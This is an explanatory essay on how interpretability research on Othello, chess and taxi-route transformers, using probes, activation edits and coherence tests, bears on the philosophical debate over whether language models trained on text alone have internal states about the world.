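# Interpretability findings in the philosophical debate over language model meaning

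## The argument from text alone, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. These models can answer questions, write programs and explain jokes, and many have learned only from text. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything in them is about the world. For example, when a model produces a true sentence about Paris, it is disputed whether the model has an internal state that concerns Paris and whether the word "Paris" in its output refers to the city. The debate long focused on how models behave and what their training leaves out. More recently, it has also drawn on the work of interpretability researchers, who study the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They have found internal structure that matches board positions, colours, places, dates and the difference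 between true and false statements. Some philosophers take these findings as a reply to the argument that text alone cannot supply meaning.

### Form, meaning and the octopus

The best-known version of that argument is *Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention, roughly what a speaker wants an audience to recognise. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays constant across occasions of use. Standing meanings also depend on something outside language, because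 there has to be some way of interpreting them, for instance by testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it provides enough signal for a system to learn either relation.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. He then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and he handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he gives the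 kind of praise B used to give to similar-looking messages, and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and O has nothing useful to offer.

The story contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first predicts that O will eventually give himself away. The second is that O lacks something even while he is getting by, since his reply about the catapult makes sense only because A makes sense of it. The prediction has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice. This doesn't cleanly refute the thesis, which concerns systems trained only to predict strings, because today's chatbots also learn from human ratings and often from images. But the argument now depends mostly on the second claim.

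Bender and Koller also offer two stricter tests. In the first, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a given photograph are jumping. They agree that both tests are absurdly unfair, and argue that this is because the training data leave out what the tests demand. They concede that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what output a given input should produce, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial access to what Java programs do. Ordinary prose might hold similar clues to the world outside the text, but how many it holds is hard to settle by reasoning alone.

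### Harnad's dictionary

This worry builds on an older one, which the cognitive scientist Harnad raised about classical artificial intelligence in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). In classical AI, a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules that respond only to the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the whole system as being about chess or medicine, but that interpretation is, in Harnad's word, "parasitic" on the fact that the symbols mean something to us, just as the meaning of the print in a book comes from its readers. He compares the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to another string, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

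Harnad's argument was about symbol systems. He thought neural networks fell outside that definition because their internal patterns do not break apart and recombine according to a formal syntax. His solution used a network to learn which features of sensory input distinguish horses from everything else, and the name "horse" would then be attached to the resulting detector. A language model trained only on text has the network that this solution requires but lacks the sensory input.

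The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate his worry for language models. A language model computes over vectors, which are lists of numbers. These are less arbitrary than classical symbols, because tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. But the similarity comes from text, and having similar vectors for "coconut" and "mango" does not by itself connect either word with fruit. Coelho Mollo and Millière take referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it refers to, to be the central one of five senses of "grounding". They distinguish it from relational grounding, which holds among words. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, agrees that relations among words are not enough, but adds that a language model could acquire referential grounding only through them, because text contains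 the traces of human dealings with the world.

### Four questions

Suppose a model receives "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". One can ask at least four things about this.

1. Do any of the model's internal states have content? That is, are they about something, in the sense that makes them accurate or inaccurate?
2. If they do, does the content concern the world (a country and its capital) or only text (which words tend to follow "France")?
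3. Does the output word "Paris" refer to Paris?
4. Does the model mean anything by the word, as a speaker does who is trying to tell someone something?

A language model's internal states could have content even if its output had no meaning, and the reverse is also possible. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do have internal states with content. They separate this from the meaning of the output by imagining a person who knows no French but sounds out French sentences phonetically. The person clearly has beliefs, but it is a separate question whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them. Conversely, the names on a printed railway timetable refer to stations, although the timetable has no internal states with content. Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a model's internal states can be grounded, without claiming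 that the model understands language or performs linguistic acts.

Harnad is mainly concerned with the content of inner symbols. Bender and Koller define meaning through intentions, so their account also involves what a speaker means. Interpretability experiments examine internal states, so they bear most directly on whether those states have content and what that content is about. Conclusions about reference, or about what the model means by its words, require further premises.

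### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the model replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. At this stage the vector for "sat" is the same whatever words surround it. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. An attention step carries information between positions: the vector at "sat" receives a weighted mixture of information from its own and earlier positions, and so can come to register that it was the cat that sat. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research,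 write this, with a rescaling step left out, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the running total once the attention step has made its addition. The list of numbers at one layer for one position is an activation. From the last activation in the sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" gets a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To produce longer text, a program picks a probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

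During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that define its layers, to make that token more probable in that context. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for each input. Training does not directly reward an accurate internal picture of anything, so if a model develops an internal map of a board or a country, it probably does so because the map helps it predict text.

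### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property off a model's activations. They run the model on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each one with the property they care about, and fit

prediction = Wx + b

where x is the activation and W and b are numbers that the probe learns from the labelled examples. The model itself does not change. Researchers then test the probe on activations it has not seen. An intervention goes further and alters the activation by hand, commonly by adding a multiple a of some direction v,

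x′ = x + av

after which the remaining layers run as usual on the altered numbers.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Goldstein and Levinstein use the prompt "I ate these", after which a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Suppose the activation at "these" is x = (3, 1), and a probe for grammatical number has learned W = (2, −1) and b = −1, with scores above zero counting as plural. The score is 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, so the probe correctly classifies the activation as plural. Adding a = −1.6 times the probe's own direction, v = (2, −1), changes the activation to x′ = (−0.2, 2.6). The new score is −0.4 − 2.6 − 1 = −4, so the probe now classifies it as singular.

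That flip follows from arithmetic, since the edit moved the activation along the direction that the probe measures. The model's output after the edit is more informative. If "apple" now becomes more probable than "apples", the later layers were relying on something that the edit changed. But suppose the later layers use only the first number plus twice the second. That sum is 3 + 2 = 5 before the edit and −0.2 + 5.2 = 5 after it, so the output stays the same. The probe in this imaginary model could be right every time even though the direction it measures has no effect on the output.

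Researchers can also intervene through amnesic probing or activation patching. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers delete the component of the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model gets worse at its task. In the example, deletion turns (3, 1) into (1, 2). Every activation gets the same score of −1 after deletion, so the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. In activation patching, researchers copy the relevant component from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output shifts accordingly.

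### What a successful probe leaves open

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned to do the task itself, using the activation only as input, or the activation may contain the information without the model ever using it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe has learned a task itself instead of extracting the answer from the model. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with probes that label each word's part of speech using 45 tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge does not help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy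 on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the control task shows that the more complex one can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The results also show how little accuracy reveals on its own. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network, keeping its word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

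*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. The ideal solver is therefore a pure memoriser, it argues, which makes the comparison with real tagging uneven. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probes run on a model with random weights, so the control score depends partly on the representation, even though it was meant to isolate the probe. Selectivity is probably best treated as a warning sign, because a low value is a good reason to distrust a probe's result but a high value is less conclusive than it seems.

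Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Chance was 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a companion experiment, starting from random vectors instead cut the accuracy for this kind of network from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and in artificial tasks Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded properties that varied randomly with respect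 to the task.

This is why researchers rely so heavily on interventions, though these have problems too. If deleting a property leaves the output unchanged, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. If an edit does change the output, it may have done so through an unintended mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind causal claims in this field, lists the assumption that patching does not activate parallel circuits that would otherwise have stayed inactive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the effect of adding a direction depends heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts, and that the edit can activate a correlated feature by accident. A change in output alone is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when editing a property changes the outputs that should depend on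 it, in the way a real change in that property would, and leaves the others unchanged.

### The argument from the inside

With these tools in hand, the reply to Bender and Koller goes roughly as follows.

1. A probe can decode some property P of a domain from the activations of a model trained only on text.
2. Changing the activation along the decoded direction changes the model's output as if P itself had changed.
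3. So the activation represents P.
4. So training on text can be enough to give a system internal states with content about the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar argument, mainly about a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. They also ask whether the model's internal structure mirrors the domain and whether training selected for the states in question. The first two steps are experimental claims, so the checks above apply to them. Step 3 is a philosophical claim. Most theories of representation require that a representation could be wrong, and a state can carry information and drive behaviour without meeting that requirement. Step 3 therefore needs some account of what the state is supposed to do.

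Step 4 again raises the question of whether a model's internal state represents the world or text. If an edit makes a model write as though Paris were in Italy, it also makes the model write the way a text that placed Paris in Italy would continue, and the output alone cannot show which description is right. Bender and Koller anticipated an appeal to internal states. They allowed that a network's vectors capture aspects of meaning, such as similarity between words, but argued that the vectors are not standing meanings, because they lack interpretations. A state that passed steps 1 to 3 would have an interpretation, or at least a serious candidate for one, but it would still not be a communicative intention, which their relation M requires.

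## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

The best-known evidence for the first two steps of this argument comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model in *Emergent World Representations* and then looked for a representation of the board in its activations. A game suits this purpose because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move and can label each activation correctly, whereas ordinary text has no equally complete set of labels.

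In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can flip discs several squares away. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, such as E3, D3 and C4, and omits the rules, the starting position and the discs' colours.

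### Training Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each of the 60 playable squares as a word. The model has eight layers, and each activation contains 512 numbers. All its weights, including the embeddings, started out random, so nothing in the set-up indicated that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 110,000 games between expert players and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the expert version, and 93.29% for an untrained model.

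There are far too many possible games for the model to have stored them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. Black has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that began with one of them, C5, from the training data. These made up a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so stored transcripts cannot explain its success. Li and colleagues point out that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may have come up in training. But the model received only moves. To benefit from a familiar position, it would have to treat different sequences as leading to the same board, which is much of what an internal board would do.

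### Finding the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with a lowest error rate of 20.4% on the synthetic version, compared with 27.6% at the same layer of an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had shown that a probe of this kind can do much of a task by itself. The untrained network is a partial check on that, since the same probe could not work out the board from its activations, which are a random scrambling of the moves. But the trained activations might still hold only the information needed to work out the board, with the probe doing the last step.

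The next test was to edit the activations. Suppose E6 holds a white disc. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted, here the same board with a black disc on E6, and α sets the size of each step. Later layers also draw on unedited activations and can undo the change, so they repeated the edit at five successive layers. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included plus the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases the average was 0.12 errors. Without the edit, the model's predictions scored 2.68 errors against the same boards.

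In another 1,000 cases, the target was a board that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 essay by Kenneth Li, gives the example of a board with two disconnected blocks of discs. The model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, against 2.59 without it. These cases help answer the objection that an edited model merely responds as if it had been given a different transcript, because no legal transcript ends in an impossible board. A sceptic could reply that small parts of each impossible board occur in real games, and that the model processes each part separately. But even those parts are arrangements of discs, which transcripts never list.

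The essay compares the model to a crow outside a window that hears two players call out their moves but cannot see their board. The crow eventually starts calling legal moves itself. The host then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. When a prankster rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Much like Bender and Koller's octopus, the crow has only messages to go on, but people can inspect and change what it has built.

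### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe on the synthetic version is almost perfect.

| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy |
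|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

For example, the disc on E5 can stay black while its label changes from "yours" to "mine". The disc is black at the start of the game. Black opens at E3, which does not affect E5. White moves next, so the disc on E5 counts as "yours". White replies at D3, which flips the disc on D4 but not the one on E5. It is now black's turn, so the disc on E5 counts as "mine".

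Suppose the model stores this label as a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose it also stores whose turn it is as a number p, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. For the black disc on E5, (m, p) is (−1, −1) after the first move and (+1, +1) after the second. For a white disc on the same square, it would be (+1, −1) when white is to move and (−1, +1) when black is. A linear probe for colour computes wm + up + b, and this score should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

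−w − u + b > 0 and w + u + b > 0,

which add up to 2b > 0. The two white cases require

w − u + b < 0 and −w + u + b < 0,

which add up to 2b < 0. No choice of w, u and b can meet all four conditions. Yet a very simple rule gets the colour right every time: the disc is black if m and p have the same sign. A probe with a hidden layer can learn that rule, and the one Li and colleagues used probably did. The 75% in the table is close to what a linear probe would score by recognising the empty squares, which make up about 53% of cases, and guessing the colour of the rest.

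The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the series of small adjustments with a single addition at each layer, along the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. This suggests that the later layers use the board in roughly the form the new probe reads. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that linear probes could read the board with these labels, with accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, because black and white had seemed the obvious labels to researchers.

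The internal board does not account for all of the model's predictions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by comparing the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, increasingly often as the game went on. Late in a game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to predict legal moves. Edits to the board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit, so the model probably uses both the board and a shortcut. Researchers have since studied such shortcuts in more detail,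 and *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests whether the two Othello models make the same predictions after different openings that reach the same position.

### Chess, and seven more models

The clearest of these results come from random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the linear method gave poor results on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the model had too little data and turned to chess, where 16 million human games were available from the website Lichess. The two chess models have 25 and 50 million weights and process each game one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from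 all the training games by the tenth turn.

A linear probe identified what stood on each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. The labels had to be relative to the player, as with Othello. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes for white and black pieces failed on models of both games. To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen picked a piece that it was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations. On a board without that piece, only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves were legal, mostly because it still output moves for the missing piece, compared with 92.0% after the edit. The edit was less precise than those in Othello because it also made the model's other pawns harder for the probe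 to identify.

Karvonen also found an internal state that corresponds to player skill rather than to anything on the board. A linear probe could tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for high skill raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the model predicts the moves of weak players. A player's strength is a fact about a person, and the rules of chess do not determine it. But the 20 moves were random, not a weak player's, so the state may track only how good the moves look.

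*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tests whether the Othello result holds for other model designs. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. After training on the full set of synthetic games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. First training the models on ordinary language often increased their error rates. For example, on the full set of human games, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with that training and 5.6% without it.

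Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", a procedure that compares two models with each other rather than testing whether a model can match moves to a physical board. It takes a set of activations from each model, F₁ and F₂, and looks for a matrix W that makes WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. Only the supervised version uses information about which activations come from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version trains a second network to distinguish WF₁ from F₂, adjusts W until that network can no longer do so, and improves the match in further rounds. The score is the average cosine similarity between matched vectors, which reaches 100% when they point in the same direction. For the seven pairs of models in their results, the unsupervised scores run from 72.6% to 97.2%.

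A high score means that two models trained on the same kind of transcript have arranged their activations similarly. It cannot show that the arrangement represents a board, because the score compares the models only with each other. The compared models were also trained on only 20,000 synthetic games each and still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so what they share is unlikely to be an accurate board. Yuan and Søgaard present their findings as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim about questions on photographs, but their experiment includes nothing equivalent to the photograph. The experiment does show that several model designs can learn the rules of Othello from transcripts.

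### What philosophers have concluded

*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) uses Othello-GPT to illustrate why evidence about a model's inner workings matters. Grzankowski criticises a study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 a range of difficult tasks and concluded from its answers that it showed sparks of general intelligence. He argues that when a child passes a psychological test, people can infer that the child reasons much as adults do because they already know that children's brains resemble adults', but they know nothing comparable about language models. Behaviour can also mislead, as it did with the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

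A model's internal workings can be evidence against understanding as well as for it. Grzankowski describes a study in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about John and Mary going shopping, after which John gives a bottle of milk to someone, whom the model names as "Mary". The researchers traced this answer to a mechanism that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. The answer is right, but Grzankowski sees no grasp of giving in how the model reaches it. His standard, taken from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is that a state represents something if a system has come to use it because it indicates that thing. Othello-GPT does better by this standard. Grzankowski concludes that if Li and colleagues are correct, their model shows "a real spark of intelligence", though he leaves open what exactly its internal state represents.

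Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the Othello studies only "tentative evidence" that transformers can acquire world models, "at least in toy domains", and note that Othello-GPT is not strictly a language model. They argue that the result would carry over to language only if text contained enough information about the world, and if the pressure to predict the next token were strong enough to make a system build a world model when simpler shortcuts are available. They think neither condition can be taken for granted.

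### From a game to a language

In Othello, the moves so far determine the entire position. The board is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once a model has the board and knows whose turn it is, the earlier moves don't help it predict which moves are legal. Kenneth Li makes this point in The Gradient and adds that for real language models, researchers know only a small part of any such world model. Othello-GPT can work out each board from the moves in its input, but a language model completing "The capital of France is" must have learned that the answer is Paris during training. So even a perfect internal board would show only that a model can keep track of a situation its input describes, not that it has stored knowledge about the world.

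Othello is also a closed domain with fixed rules. Each of its 64 squares has only three possible states, and the synthetic transcripts contain no illegal moves. Ordinary text contains mistakes, lies and fiction, and no set of rules determines which sentence may come next. Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games from this one small domain, while a language model has to divide its capacity among everything people write about.

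A 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, which Millière and Buckner discuss, comes a little closer to language. It used language models further trained on short English instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The researchers took two texts, one in which a first beaker is drained and one in which a second beaker is drained. They then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. No input had described both beakers as empty, but the model's continuations fitted that situation more often than continuations from either original text did, though not always. The domain is still small and simple, and the text describes each change.

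In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, supports reliable predictions and connects to the target through stable "bridge principles", such as the rule that a certain token stands for a certain square. He counts Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and rules. He separates the question of whether language models understand language from the question of whether that gives them an understanding of the world, and each needs its own evidence and bridge principles. On this account, the step from Othello to language is harder than it looks, because a simple, fixed rule links Othello tokens to squares, while the link between the word "Paris" and a city is disputed.

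The Othello result refutes the sweeping claim that training on next-token prediction can never produce more than a list of surface correlations. Its bearing on Bender and Koller is more limited, because they had already allowed that a model might learn some meaning from clues like the unit tests in their Java example. Othello-GPT is an extreme case of this, since every move in a transcript is an example of what was legal on the board at that point.

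### Is the board anything beyond the moves?

A sceptic can also argue that Othello notation is itself a small language, and that the supposed board is part of its grammar. A program that predicts which brackets may come next in a string such as "(()(" has to track how many brackets are still open, in this case two. That number appears nowhere in the string, and editing it inside the program would change the predictions to match. Yet few people would say that the program represents a world beyond brackets. Since the moves determine the board, the board might be just a more complicated count of this kind.

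Coelho Mollo and Millière probably give the best reply. They argue that games have "worlds" of their own, containing pieces, positions and moves, and that the rules govern those things and not the notation. Players could rename every square and the same discs would still flip. They could also play without writing anything down, as most people do. The number of open brackets, by contrast, doesn't exist apart from the brackets. On this view, what happens on boards produces the patterns in transcripts, so a model that recovers the board has recovered something that explains the text.

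This reply fits some of the models better than others. Most of the strongest Othello evidence comes from synthetic games, which nobody played on a physical board. If the model's states are about anything beyond the moves, they may have to be about an abstract object such as "the Othello board", as Grzankowski suggests in a footnote. Karvonen's chess models are a better case, although the edits to them were less precise. People played those games and chose their moves by looking at the positions, so something outside the transcripts did shape what the transcripts contain.

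Even then, the sceptic could compare the board to the meaning of "and", which depends entirely on how the word relates to other expressions. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that predicting tokens may give a model the further function of predicting legal moves, and that this function supplies a standard of correctness outside the notation. They present this answer as more speculative than their case for models trained with human feedback. It depends on whether a state's function can involve the game that produced the tokens as well as the tokens that training rewarded.

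## Tests of whether the internal model is coherent

A model can do well on probes and edits and still lack a consistent picture of its domain. A probe checks one property at one moment, and most edits check only the model's next prediction. But an Othello position also determines which longer sequences of moves can legally follow, so a model that relies on the position should respond the same way to any two openings that lead to it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, and several models that had done very well on the usual measures failed them.

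### Same state, same continuations

The tests apply to any domain that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that determines, for each state and token, either the next state or that the token is illegal. One example is a travel card that holds at most two rides. The token "ride" uses up one ride, and "top-up" refills the card to two. The card starts full, and "ride" is illegal when the card is empty.

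| Rides left | After "ride" | After "top-up" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | illegal | 2 |

The histories "top-up" and "ride, top-up" both leave a full card, so exactly the same continuations are legal after each. The histories "top-up" and "ride" leave two rides and one ride. Both tokens are legal next in either case, so the difference appears only in longer continuations such as "ride, ride", which is legal after "top-up" and illegal after "ride". The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that for any two states in an automaton with no superfluous states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be long.

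The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it more than a minimum probability, here 1%. Suppose a model rejects a ride whenever two of the last three tokens were rides. It accepts the continuation "ride, ride" after "top-up", but not after "ride, top-up", where it rejects the continuation's second ride. Both histories leave the card full, so the model fails the test on this pair.

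The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes between the two histories that match a real difference in what is legal. A model that accepted every token after every history would get a perfect compression score, since it treats all histories alike, but its recall would be zero.

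A language model with an incoherent internal model can still score well if researchers only check whether its predictions are legal. Vafa's team imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs. Choosing a column at random takes no knowledge of the board, yet it is legal in more than 99% of positions. Near-perfect next-token prediction therefore guarantees very little about the world model, even though perfect prediction would guarantee that it is perfect.

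### Taxi routes and Othello openings

The team then trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The models were never given the real street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

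Almost every turn these models predict is legal, and a linear probe can identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The shortest-route model finds a true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The new tests, which the team also ran on the two original Othello models, lead to a different conclusion.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
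| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's compression score is 100% when the test covers only one turn ahead, but falls to 50% with longer continuations. To see what map the model might be using, the team drew one from its routes, adding a false street only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The team also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors in following a correct map do not explain the model's routes.

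Detours show the practical effect of an incoherent internal model. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The model trained on altered street lengths did worse, at 52% and 3%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. Training on more varied routes evidently helps, and so can a different training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on Manhattan taxi rides for transformers that also learn to predict their own next internal state.

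The Othello model trained on synthetic games passes these tests. Most of the best probing and editing results come from the same model, so the tests strengthen the case that it represents the board internally. The model trained on championship games fails badly. This may be partly because expert players avoid many legal moves, so a move may get a low probability because it is bad, not because it is illegal. The avoidance of bad moves explains less of the compression score, since a bad move is bad however the position arose. But the order of moves may also reveal something about the players, as Karvonen's finding about skill in chess suggests, and a good predictor of human games would use that information.

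The team also gave several language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every puzzle that had only one solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it judged further clues the same way for both in only 21% of cases.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

The 1% threshold in these tests is somewhat arbitrary. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid it by testing only whether a model ever makes an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 chess models and played them against a program that always picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

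All 24 models made illegal moves. One model trained on ten million random games made them in 97% of its games against the program, although more than 99.7% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attack on the internal board, choosing moves that made a linear probe's reading of it as wrong as possible. This worked less well, succeeding 54% of the time against the model trained on ten million random games. About 86% of the illegal moves it provoked from that model were also illegal on the board the probe decoded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their models.

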